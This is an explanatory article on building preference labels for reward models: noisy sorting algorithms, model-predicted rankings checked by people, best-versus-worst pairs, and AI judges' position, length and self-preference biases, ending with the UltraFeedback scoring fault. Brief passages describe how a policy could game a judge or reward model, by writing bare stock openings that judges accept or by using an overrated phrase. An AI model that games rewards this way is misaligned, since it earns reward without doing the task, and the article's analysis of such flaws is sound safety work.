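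A developer who turns a finished ranking into preference labels will get few wrong labels if the items are close to their true positions, because the number of wrongly ordered pairs is never greater than the total dislocation (the sum of the items' distances from their true positions). If 1,000 items are on average two places from their true positions, at most 2,000 of the 499,500 possible labels are wrong, or 0.4%, even if 20% of the comparisons were wrong. But a developer whose policy already writes good answers needs labels that separate good answers from slightly better ones, and those labels are the least reliable.

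### How RiffleSort repairs a list as it grows

Braverman and Mossel's procedure for finding the most likely order is not practical, because the proven limit on its running time is n raised to a power above 100,000. RiffleSort, from Geissmann and colleagues' 2025 paper, achieves the same growth rates for dislocation in O(n log n) time if p is below 1/4.

RiffleSort first sorts a random sample of about √n items. It then adds the remaining items in random batches, each about as large as the list so far. With 10,000 items, it starts with 100 and adds the rest in seven batches. Random selection ensures that the order of the existing list doesn't depend on errors in comparisons with items still to come.

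RiffleSort places each new item using a noisy binary search that never repeats a comparison. To get another answer about part of the list, the search compares the new item with a different item nearby. The list is only roughly in order, so the search divides it into blocks wide enough that every item in one block is truly below every item two blocks further up. It searches the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks separately. The position it finds is usually off by no more than a constant multiple of the list's current maximum dislocation.

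RiffleSort inserts the whole batch at once, which can multiply the maximum dislocation by a constant factor. A local sorting step brings the dislocation back down before the next batch so that the increases don't compound. The forerunner of this step, Window Sort, is easier to follow. *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure that compares each item with its neighbours inside a window, counts its wins, and reorders the list by those counts. It then halves the window and repeats. An item that is far too low will beat most of its neighbours, so its count moves it up.

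LiRE has no such step. In the earlier example, one wrong answer left the best of 16 items in eighth place, which then made the next item's search go wrong. If the misplaced item had been compared with its neighbours, it would probably have won nearly every time, including against the items above it.

RiffleSort's error limit of 1/4, however, applies only when all pairs have the same error rate. If a developer knows only that no pair's error rate exceeds p, then p must be below 1/11 for the guarantees to hold. The constants in the proof are also so large that the bound on an item's expected dislocation is above 4.9 million places, which is no use for a list of 1,000 items.

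Experiments suggest that local repair in Window Sort tolerates a much higher error probability p than the proofs cover. The proof for the standard version requires p below 1/32, but in the experiments maximum dislocation appeared to stay of order log n for p up to about 1/4.

### Why an economical sort hides its mistakes

*TSSort* (Hees, Adrian and colleagues, 2011) points out that many modern sorting procedures make no unnecessary comparisons. A wrong answer therefore contradicts none of the others, as with SeqRank and LiRE.

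QuickSort, another standard procedure, picks a random item as the pivot and compares every other item with it. It then sorts the items above and below the pivot separately in the same way. *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) proves that QuickSort always finishes and never compares a pair twice, however many answers are wrong. If coin tosses decided every answer, QuickSort would still return a complete ranking. On a long list, it would use roughly a quarter fewer comparisons than with perfect answers, so a developer would not notice the problem from the ranking or the running time.

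Hees and colleagues' alternative, TSSort, keeps an estimated score and a margin of uncertainty for each item, using the rating system that Microsoft developed for Xbox players. It favours comparisons between items whose likely score ranges overlap most. In simulations with 10% of answers flipped, it handled the errors well on lists of up to 512 items, while merge sort and QuickSort did poorly. Hees and colleagues found no way to tell from the scores when the list was sorted well enough, so they suggest stopping after n log₂ n comparisons.

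Maystre and Grossglauser proved that when QuickSort misjudges some comparisons, the total dislocation of its output is at most twice the sum of the rank gaps between the misjudged pairs. Misjudging two neighbours adds two places to this bound, while misjudging items 50 ranks apart adds 100. The bound holds for any pattern of errors, including systematic ones.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators rarely misjudge items whose scores are far apart. Maystre and Grossglauser showed that, under this model, a single run of QuickSort on n items has total dislocation (the sum of each item's distance from its correct place) of order n, provided the scores are spread fairly evenly. No method that compares each pair at most once can achieve a better growth rate. If neighbouring items differ by one point on average, the expected dislocation averages at most four places per item.

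For larger comparison budgets, they recommend sorting the same items repeatedly. The developer discards the resulting rankings and fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the answers. Each run uses different pivots, so it covers some new pairs. Items close in rank are compared repeatedly, because other answers rarely determine their order.

One test used 100 kinds of sushi and answers taken from the rankings of 5,000 people. After slightly under 1,000 comparisons, enough for one full sort, repeated sorting was as accurate as Bayesian methods that calculate which pair would be most informative. Those methods took several hours to select 10,000 pairs, while sorting took a fraction of a second. A simpler rule of always choosing the pair with the closest estimated scores did worse as the number of comparisons grew, because it kept selecting the same few pairs that were hard to separate.

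Another test ranked 6,120 animated images by how well they expressed happiness. After a million comparisons, choosing pairs at random gave a total dislocation 14% higher than repeated QuickSort and 23% higher than repeated merge sort. Repeated merge sort needed about half as many comparisons as random selection to reach the same accuracy.

In both tests, repeating a question could produce a different answer, because the sushi answers came from a randomly chosen person each time and the image answers came from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to real votes. If errors instead persist when a comparison is repeated, sorting again adds information only by comparing new pairs.

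### Sorting with a learned comparator

A trained model can also make the comparisons. If it always gives the same answer to the same pair, asking again won't correct its errors. It may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *An Efficient Reduction of Ranking to Classification* (Ailon and Mohri, 2007) proves that QuickSort with random pivots still produces a ranking in which, on average, the share of wrongly ordered pairs is at most twice the share the model would misjudge if it compared every pair.

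When the items fall into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable, and only the order between classes matters, the average shares are equal. QuickSort needs on the order of n log n comparisons for this, while an earlier method with a weaker guarantee needed on the order of n².

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the model wrongly prefers C to A but judges the other two pairs correctly. If QuickSort picks B as the pivot, it never compares A with C, and the ranking is right. If it picks A or C, two of the three pairs end up in the wrong order. With a random pivot, the ranking therefore has 1.33 wrong pairs on average, although the model misjudges only one. Choosing the pivot at random matters because, as Ailon and Mohri show, no deterministic method can guarantee less than double the error, even with two classes.

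Unlike the dislocation bounds, this guarantee does not require errors to be random or independent. If a model misjudges 5% of all pairs because it favours long answers, at most 10% of the pairs in the ranking will be wrong on average. The guarantee only limits how much the error can grow. A good sorting method can bring the share of wrong pairs towards zero as the list gets longer if errors are independent, but if they are systematic, the share may stay at 5% or double.

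### Where labelling departs from the theory

The dislocation bounds assume that errors on different pairs are independent. Braverman and Mossel note that a weaker condition is enough, namely that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong, by a fixed margin, whatever the other answers were. Systematic errors violate even this condition. A long, poor response that has beaten ten short, good ones will probably beat an eleventh. Local repair cannot move it down, because its length also lets it beat its new neighbours. In a list of 1,000, it could end up hundreds of places too high.

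Theorists have begun to relax the assumption that errors are independent. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) gives a guarantee for backtracking search when errors are correlated, provided their probabilities meet a condition. The search repeats its checks more often deeper in the search tree.

Sorting can take much more work when false answers follow no probability rule. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) considers a reviewer who sees a complete ranking and either confirms it or names a pair in the wrong order. If the reviewer is always truthful, finding the right order takes on the order of n log n rounds. Each false correction adds on the order of n more rounds. A developer who revises rankings in response to complaints should therefore check each complaint before acting on it.

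A constant error rate is also unrealistic. If errors are independent between rounds, the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply error rates of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. The Bradley–Terry model predicts lower error rates for stronger preferences, but even 15% is above the limit of 1/11 (about 9%) in RiffleSort's proof for varying error rates.

In a long list, some neighbouring items will be so similar that comparing them is close to a coin toss. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, note that some methods for finding the exact order never stop if two items are truly tied. Their method lets an item be ranked too high as long as it would win at least 50% − ε of its comparisons with any item below it, for a small ε that the developer chooses. To rank n items, it needs on the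 order of n log n/ε² comparisons, times a factor that grows very slowly with n. Halving ε therefore requires about four times as many comparisons.

This result still requires preferences to follow a single order. It also requires that, among any three items, the preference for the best over the worst be at least as clear as the preference for the best over the middle one or for the middle one over the worst. Without any constraint on the comparison probabilities, ranking n items takes on the order of n² comparisons. A list of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, about 50 times as many as an error-free sort would compare.

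Differences in taste are a problem even when each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer the shorter answer and 40% always prefer the longer one. If a random annotator answers each question, the theory treats the minority's answers as independent errors with probability p = 0.4. Gu and Xu's formula then requires about 43 times as many answers as an error-free sort. The extra answers would establish the majority's ranking with near certainty and discard the minority's preferences as noise.

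Growth rates matter little for the short lists typical of language-model data. With eight responses to a prompt, a developer can ask about every pair instead of sorting, and the 11 or more extra answers can reveal mistakes that sorting would miss.

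## Starting from a ranking that a model predicted

Asking people to compare every pair is practical for eight responses but not for a thousand. A reward model or a judge model can rank a thousand responses at almost no cost. The developer can then turn the ranking directly into labels or have people check it.

### Checking a predicted order

Suppose a model has ranked 1,000 items correctly. People can confirm the ranking with 999 comparisons, one for each pair of neighbours, because transitivity then settles all the other pairs. Sorting the items from scratch would take them roughly 8,500 to 10,000 comparisons. But if some neighbours are in the wrong order, these checks don't show where the misplaced items belong.

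*Sorting with Predictions* (Bai and Coester, 2023) describes a procedure that also repairs the order. It combines quick comparisons that may be wrong with slow ones that are always right. Here, the quick comparisons come from the model and the slow ones from people.

The procedure inserts the items in random order into a binary search tree. A search starts at the top of the tree and moves left if the new item is worse than the item it meets, or right if it is better, until it reaches an empty spot. Each insertion has up to three steps:

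1. The model's predictions alone guide the new item to a provisional place.
2. A person compares it with the two items that would be its neighbours there. If it belongs between them, the insertion is finished. Otherwise, the procedure goes back up the path until human answers confirm that the item belongs somewhere below that point.
3. Human answers alone guide the item down from there.

A wrong prediction near the bottom of the tree means redoing only a few steps. One near the top means redoing many, but this is rare if the model is wrong about only a few items, because the random order makes those items unlikely to be near the top. The expected number of human comparisons is at most a constant times

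Σ log₂(2 + ηᵢ)

Here ηᵢ is the number of other items that the model would put in the wrong order relative to item i. Bai and Coester proved that no method can achieve a better growth rate. The table gives the sum for 1,000 items when ηᵢ is the same for every item.

| Wrong predictions per item | Share of predictions that are wrong | Value of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 30 | 3% | 5,000 |
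| 100 | 10% | 6,700 |
| 300 | 30% | 8,200 |
| 500 | 50% | 9,000 |

These values are not exact counts, because of the constant. For example, with perfect predictions the procedure needs about 1,985 human comparisons, since nearly every insertion takes two checks. But the table shows how quickly the savings shrink as the model becomes less accurate. A model that is right 97% of the time roughly halves the sum, while one that is right 70% of the time barely lowers it.

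Errors take fewer human comparisons to correct when they all involve the same item, such as one grossly overrated answer. If the model misplaces one item completely but orders the other 999 correctly, the sum is only about 1,600. If the predictions are useless, the procedure needs at most as many human comparisons as QuickSort (about 11,000 for 1,000 items), plus an extra term of order n log log n for the checks.

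A developer can reduce wrong predictions before involving people by asking the model each question ten times and taking the majority answer. If the model's errors are independent each time rather than persistent, this cuts an error rate of 10% to at most 0.6%, which lowers the sum from 6,700 to about 3,000.

Developers can also use several models without knowing which is best. Once an item is in its final place, they can tell from its position which models' predictions about it were wrong, without extra human work. Bai and Coester use these past errors to choose a model for each new insertion, and their bound is the same, up to a constant, as if the developer had known the best model from the start.

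How the model produces the ranking also affects its quality. *JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) had a language model rank search results by relevance. Ranking them all at once scored 57.7 out of 100 on a standard measure of the order of the top ten. Ranking small overlapping groups and combining the comparisons they implied scored 70.9.

### When the human checks are wrong

Bai and Coester's guarantee assumes that every human answer is right. But checking neighbours in the predicted ranking means asking about the pairs people most often misjudge. If 6% of answers are wrong, checking the 999 neighbouring pairs in a correct ranking of 1,000 items will produce about 60 false alarms.

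In Bai and Coester's procedure, a false alarm usually does little harm. If a person wrongly says that a new item is worse than its lower neighbour, the procedure goes back to that neighbour and repeats the comparison. If the person makes the same mistake again, the item ends up one place too low.

A model's mistake does much more harm when a person wrongly confirms it. Suppose the item at the top of the tree is of middling quality, and the model predicts that the best item is worse than it. If its other predictions are correct, the best item's provisional place is just below the middling one. Only the human comparison of these two items can reveal the error. If the person makes the same mistake, the best item ends up about 500 places too low.

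If the model misjudges 10% of pairs and people independently misjudge 6%, both will misjudge only 0.6% of pairs. If they share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the figure could be as high as 6%. Shared biases are likely because reward models learn from human labels. Repeating the human checks reduces only errors that vary from one check to the next, and it uses up some of the savings from using a model's ranking.

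### Anchoring

People may also agree with a model simply because they have seen its answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this anchoring effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The workers matched excerpts from community conversations to a list of themes, and some of them saw labels suggested by a language model.

Workers who saw suggestions largely adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues evaluated the models against these labels, measured performance rose significantly. Evaluating a model against labels that people chose after seeing suggestions can therefore make the model look more accurate than it is.

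The suggestions did not save time either. In the main set of conversations, workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, although those with suggestions also had to rate them. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers. The failure rate on questions that tested basic understanding did not change significantly, so carelessness probably does not explain the effect.

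The experiment tested suggested labels on a subjective task, not suggested orders, and people may be harder to sway when one answer is clearly better. Still, developers can easily avoid the risk by hiding the model's prediction, since Bai and Coester's procedure only needs people to compare pairs of items. The interface should also randomise which item appears first, so that its position doesn't reveal the prediction. Asking people to correct a ranked list would show them the prediction.

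### Combining predictions with human comparisons

Instead of checking a finished ranking, a developer can keep updating the model's scores as human answers arrive. Whether this works depends on what the model can learn from those answers. Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, compared three kinds of model:

- A feature-based model calculates each item's score from measurable properties of its content. It cannot separate two items if people judge them by something that those properties leave out.
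- A model without features learns a separate score for each item from comparisons alone.
- A hybrid adds a separate correction for each item to the feature-based score. A penalty on large corrections encourages the model to rely on the features where they are informative.

The tests used existing human comparisons of 100 images by distortion, 935 political advertisements by negativity and 6,072 photographs of people by apparent age. For the advertisements and photographs, the feature-based models improved quickly at first, but more human answers then made little difference. The model without features improved slowly but steadily. The hybrids improved as quickly as the feature-based models, without levelling off.

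The feature-based models did well on the distorted images because the features already captured most of what people were judging. A plateau is therefore a sign that the features are missing something, and collecting more comparisons will not fix that without item-specific corrections.

These corrections apply only to items that people have compared. In another test, Bergström and colleagues started with 3,000 photographs and added 3,072 new ones after 10,000 comparisons. Error then rose only slightly for the feature-based model, moderately for the hybrid, and sharply for the model without features. A hybrid can therefore improve the labels for a fixed set of outputs, but its item-specific corrections won't help a reward model score the new outputs that a policy produces during training.

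### Turning the top and bottom into a preference pair

The cheapest option is to use the predicted ranking without having humans check it. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) generated 64 responses to each prompt, used a preference model to find the best and worst, and recorded these two as a preference pair. It then trained a new reward model on an equal mix of these pairs and the original labels.

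In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model trained on half of the available human labels agreed with 70.9% of held-out human judgments. Adding pairs that a model had labelled by comparing only two responses lowered agreement to 70.2%. Adding pairs made from the responses it ranked best and worst out of 64 raised agreement to 72.5%. Pace and colleagues also found, using GPT-4 as the judge, that the new labels were more accurate when the pairs were chosen from more responses.

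A wide gap helps because only large model errors can reverse the order. Errors that shift two responses' scores by one point relative to each other can flip the label if the responses truly differ by half a point, but not if they differ by three.

Pace and colleagues prove a guarantee for very large pools of responses. It assumes that the model's predicted probability is within ε of the true probability for every pair. If some pair in the pool has a near-certain winner, the model must give that winner a probability of at least about 1 − ε. The pair that the model selects has at least as high a predicted probability, so its true probability is at least about 1 − 2ε. With ε at 0.1, the label is right at least 80% of the time.

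The guarantee depends on the model's largest error, so if the model badly overrates even a few unusual responses, ε is large and the guarantee is useless. Choosing the highest- and lowest-ranked responses makes overrated ones more likely to appear in the training data, because a response can rank first by being good, being overrated, or both.

To see how these effects combine, suppose that true quality and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. The table gives approximate results for pairs made from the highest and lowest scores.

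| Responses ranked | Wrong labels | Average overrating of the top response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.4 points |
| 4 | 11% | 0.7 points |
| 16 | 1% | 1.2 points |
| 64 | 0.1% | 1.7 points |

As the pool grows, the labels become more accurate, but the top response becomes more overrated. If the errors are random, a larger pool is still better because the labels don't record the scores. The bottom response is underrated by the same amount on average, so the gap between the two scores exaggerates the true difference.

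A systematic error in the model's ranking affects more pairs as the number of responses per prompt grows. Suppose 1% of responses contain a phrase that the model hugely overrates. The phrase appears in 2% of pools of two responses and 47% of pools of 64, and a response containing it nearly always ranks first. With pools of 64, almost half of the pairs therefore have the phrase in the winning response, and almost none have it in the losing one. Most of these labels may still be right, because the losing response is usually poor, but a reward model trained on them could learn that the phrase itself is good, which is an exploitable error. Checking label accuracy would not reveal this, so an auditor should also look for features that are much more common among the winners than in the pool as a whole.

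Pace and colleagues warned that a large pool could exploit flaws in the model in this way, but saw no decline with up to 64 responses. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found a decline when they used such pairs to train policies directly with DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on an automatic benchmark was 48.2% with five responses per prompt and 42.0% with 400. The 48.2% figure comes from an earlier paper, but Xiao and colleagues' own runs with 5 to 200 responses also showed a decline.

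Overrated winners don't seem to be the main cause. Xiao and colleagues got better results by choosing a losing response about two standard deviations below the average score instead of the lowest-scoring one. They then took the winner from all 400 responses and the loser from a random five, which raised the win rate to 49.1%. Pairs of the highest and lowest scores also gave the lowest training loss, so they suspected overfitting. A very narrow gap was worse still, with a win rate of 34.6% when both responses scored well above average. However, an automatic benchmark may share some of the reward model's biases and so miss some overrating.

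Large pools also leave gaps in what the pairs cover. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that as the pool grows, comparisons between middling responses become rare, while the score gaps that a new reward model learns become wider. They analyse pairs that match the best of N responses with a separate random one. If there are many possible responses, the learned gap between A and B is approximately

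(N − 1) × ln(F(A) / F(B))

Here F is the share of responses that rank no higher than the one in question. If one response ranks above 90% of the others and a second ranks above half of them, the learned gap with N = 4 implies that the first would beat the second 85% of the time. With N = 16, it implies 99.98% for the same pair.

Pukdee and colleagues assume that the ranking is correct. If the ranking came from another reward model, F describes that model's ranking, so the new model learns it, including its mistakes. A larger N makes the new model more confident in those mistakes.

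They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are easy to get. In a test on UltraFeedback prompts, 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with N = 16 and required half as many generated responses. But those labels came from the same reward model that defined the right answers, so none of them were wrong. When the model supplying the labels can make mistakes, a small N also leads to more flipped labels, and Pace and colleagues found that adding such labels at N = 2 made the reward model worse.

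## Labels from AI judges

A reward model needs human labels before it can rank anything, but a general-purpose language model can act as a judge straight away because it follows written instructions. Developers then need people only to write the instructions and check samples of the results. But nearly all the labels come from one source, so any flaw in that source recurs throughout the dataset.

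### How a judge produces labels

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 16 principles for an AI judge to use in comparing pairs of answers, and picked one at random for each comparison. They recorded the probability the judge gave to each answer, rather than only which one it chose. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 70%, the reward model is trained to predict a 70% chance that A wins, so an uncertain judgment has less influence than a confident one. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and the team got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

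The reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons inferred by this AI judge and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons given directly by people.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on AI labels alone. An AI judge may favour whichever answer comes first, so they showed it each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

In other datasets, the judge scores each answer. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and also gave an overall score. A developer who wants preference labels must reduce these numbers to one chosen and one rejected answer. This discards the size of the gap between their scores and hides any conflict between the separate ratings.

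### The case for AI feedback

Lee and colleagues asked people to compare policies trained with AI or human feedback against a baseline trained only on example answers. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the AI-feedback policy to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. On prompts that tested harmlessness, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the baseline.

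AI labels are also far cheaper, as Lambert's estimates showed, and more consistent. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices only 68% of the time, while a judge that runs without random sampling will nearly always repeat its verdict. If the judge's instructions are wrong, the developer can change them and relabel everything. However, such a judge also repeats its mistakes, so its consistency is not evidence of accuracy.

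Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that some of the gains from AI feedback came from using a stronger model as the labeller. In the pipelines they examined, developers first trained a policy on example answers from GPT-3.5 and then improved it with labels from GPT-4. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the example answers instead, training on those answers alone beat the two-stage pipelines. This suggests that the second stage had mostly made up for the weaker model used in the first.

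Lee and colleagues' results partly counter Sharma and colleagues' evidence. In one test, Lee and colleagues' judge was no larger than the policy, and people still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time. That judge agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for their largest judge. The policy therefore improved even though more than a third of the labels differed from human ones. Sharma and colleagues' evidence is also weaker because they used GPT-4 to evaluate the policies, and it may favour policies that imitate its own answers.

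### When AI labels match human ones

How often AI judges agree with humans depends heavily on the task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine models from seven families with the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. On AlphaNLI, a dataset that asks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, the best judge matched the majority on 91.2% of items. Two other datasets, SNLI and MNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best judge on each dataset matched the majority on 84.2% of SNLI items and 71.8% of MNLI items. These tasks are simpler than comparing two long answers, but few preference datasets have such a firm human standard.

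When a task has a checkable answer, an AI judge can be worse than a simple program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers. In one test on maths problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Judges usually lean towards accepting, with exceptions such as a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

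A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. In another study in the review, a judge without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Developers should therefore measure agreement on outputs from the policy they intend to train, and again as that policy improves.

### Why a judge's errors recur

Suppose 40 annotators label equal shares of a dataset, and one of them always picks the longer answer. That habit affects 2.5% of the labels. If a single AI judge labels the whole dataset and has the same habit, it affects every pair in which one answer is longer.

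Some judges have an extreme preference for one position. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 judges that had compared the same answers in both orders. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer more than 99% of the time, so its labels depended almost entirely on the order. If a developer randomises the order, such a judge produces random errors in about half the labels. If the developer always puts a new model's answer first, that model wins nearly every time, which is a systematic error.

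Averaging the results from the two orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it also understates real differences in quality. Suppose a judge with no position preference would pick the better of two answers 73% of the time. If the judge instead had a position preference strong enough to pick the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, then under the logistic model in *OSCAR*, the better answer would win 96% of the time when it came first and 23% when it came second, an average of 60%.

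Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that, for answers of nearly equal quality, this averaging multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by 1 − D². D is the share of equally good pairs in which the judge picks the first answer, minus the share in which it picks the second. The judge in the example has a D of 0.8, so it appears only 36% as sensitive as it is. A developer could mistake a judge with a strong position preference for one that cannot recognise quality.

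Developers can instead keep only pairs where the judge picks the same winner in both orders. If the two verdicts are independent, this rule keeps 25% of the example judge's pairs, and 88% of those labels are correct. For a judge without the position preference, accuracy would also be 88%, but the rule would keep 61% of pairs. Filtering also reduces the share of close comparisons in the dataset, because the example judge would keep 18% of equally matched pairs but 69% of pairs with a three-point gap in quality.

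Length is harder to control than position, because a developer cannot swap the lengths of two answers as easily. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took answers that contained a list and padded them with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. All three models are now old, but the gap between them shows that a developer has to test each judge separately for length bias.

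*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favoured policies trained on data from the judge itself, from a model with a shared lineage or from another model in the same family. This bias can be impossible to detect from the verdicts alone. If every judge comes from one family and rates that family's answers highly, the labels would be the same whether the answers are better or the judges are biased. *OSCAR* describes a case with two families in which this problem remains. Human labels on some of the same pairs can distinguish better answers from biased judging.

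Some judge errors are exploitable. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which answers consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, with no solution. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers on average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. A policy can easily learn to write such answers if they earn a reward.

### Judges whose preferences form cycles

A judge's verdicts may also fail to fit any single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models four sets of 50 items. The models compared every pair within each set, with four wordings of the question and the items presented in both orders. They judged which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, which joke was funnier and whom a runaway car should hit.

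If a model has one score for each item and its choices vary only through random noise, it should pick the higher-scoring item more consistently as the gap between the scores widens. So if it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All seven models broke this rule more than random noise could explain, on every task, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. In the car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

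Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several transitive orders. Regenwetter and colleagues explained people's apparent cycles in the same way. This explanation can't account for every case, because in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting mixture contained only one order, but the choices still violated transitivity.

The items in these experiments were not answers to prompts, but Chawla and colleagues also cite research in which judges compared language models. The judges' verdicts were intransitive, so the final ranking depended on which model served as the baseline.

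Transitive closure is therefore riskier with a judge than the judge's low random error might suggest, because it can add labels that differ from the verdicts the judge would give. It is also less useful, because a developer can get every verdict directly for little money. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 56 calls, which would cost less than 60 cents at Lambert's price of under one cent per label. The developer can then also count the cycles in the verdicts.

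### Why adding judges helps little

A panel of judges can correct an error only if its members don't all make the same one. Kohli measured this with φ, the average correlation between the judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. A panel of k judges then carries as much information as this number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

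The nine judges on MNLI had a correlation φ of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Five judges already provided 1.96, and at this correlation even a very large panel could not exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, nine AI judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, human annotators | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Accuracy of best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
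| Accuracy of panel majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94% | 92% | 96% |

The prediction in the last row accounts for some items being harder than others, so shared difficulty explains little of the shortfall. Human annotators also made some of the same errors, but to a lesser extent. Kohli got a similar result, 2.0 effective votes, when the nine models chose between pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

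All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, but 9.1% of those labels disagreed with the human majority. Judges of the same quality whose errors were independent would almost never have been unanimously wrong. On 51 items, no judge gave the human majority's label. About half of the wrong labels on those items were cases where a judge called a pair of sentences contradictory and people did not.

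Kohli tried combining the votes by weighting judges by their accuracy and by estimating each judge's error pattern. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a better result for panels. Its 21 judge configurations labelled product data and amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Kohli's panel did not beat its best judge, but it did beat the average one, with 72.0% accuracy on MNLI compared with 67.5%. A panel can therefore protect a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, though one with enough human labels to find out may do as well with a single judge, at a ninth of the cost.

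Adding judges from different model families helps more than adding new prompts for the same model. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By the formula above, an unlimited number of judges would be worth at most 1.9 independent votes at the within-family correlation and 2.9 at the between-family correlation.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and to 3.36 on UltraFeedback. It also showed that the judges' shared errors can mislead an auditor. In repeated samples of 100 answer pairs, a test that counted every judge's vote as separate evidence gave a statistically significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. An auditor should therefore report the number of pairs, since multiplying it by the number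 of judges exaggerates the evidence.

### The UltraFeedback fault

Errors can also enter a judge's scores after the judge has given them. UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers scored by GPT-4. A processing fault turned some of the lowest overall scores into the highest.

Argilla, a company that makes software for inspecting training data, found the fault by looking at examples. Its team sorted the dataset by the rating of the chosen answer and noticed that some top-rated answers were poor. They then displayed GPT-4's written critique beside each rating and saw that some answers rated 10, the highest possible, had highly negative critiques. The team soon found hundreds of such cases and narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

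By then, the same mismatch had spread to the preference data used for Zephyr, an open chatbot from Hugging Face's H4 team. Argilla reported the bug to UltraFeedback's developers and the H4 team.

The direction of the fault made it especially harmful. Each pair matched the top-rated answer with a random one of the other three, so a worst answer with the top score became the chosen answer, and the label was wrong whichever answer it was paired with. The opposite fault, giving the best answer the lowest score, would have made that answer the rejected one only a third of the time and left it out of the pair otherwise.

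Sorting by rating worked well because the fault had moved the bad examples to the top. If 2,000 of 64,000 prompts are faulty, a random sample of 50 contains one or two of them on average and has about a one in five chance of containing none. Another easy check is to compare each score with the judge's written reasons, which software could do for the whole dataset.

Wu wrote that correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. The fault affected only two thousand prompts, about 3% of the dataset, so it cannot explain most of those changes. While the original scores had not yet been fixed, Argilla had switched to the average of GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Most of the changes must have come from this new scoring rule. The preferred response therefore often depended on which of GPT-4's scores the developer used.

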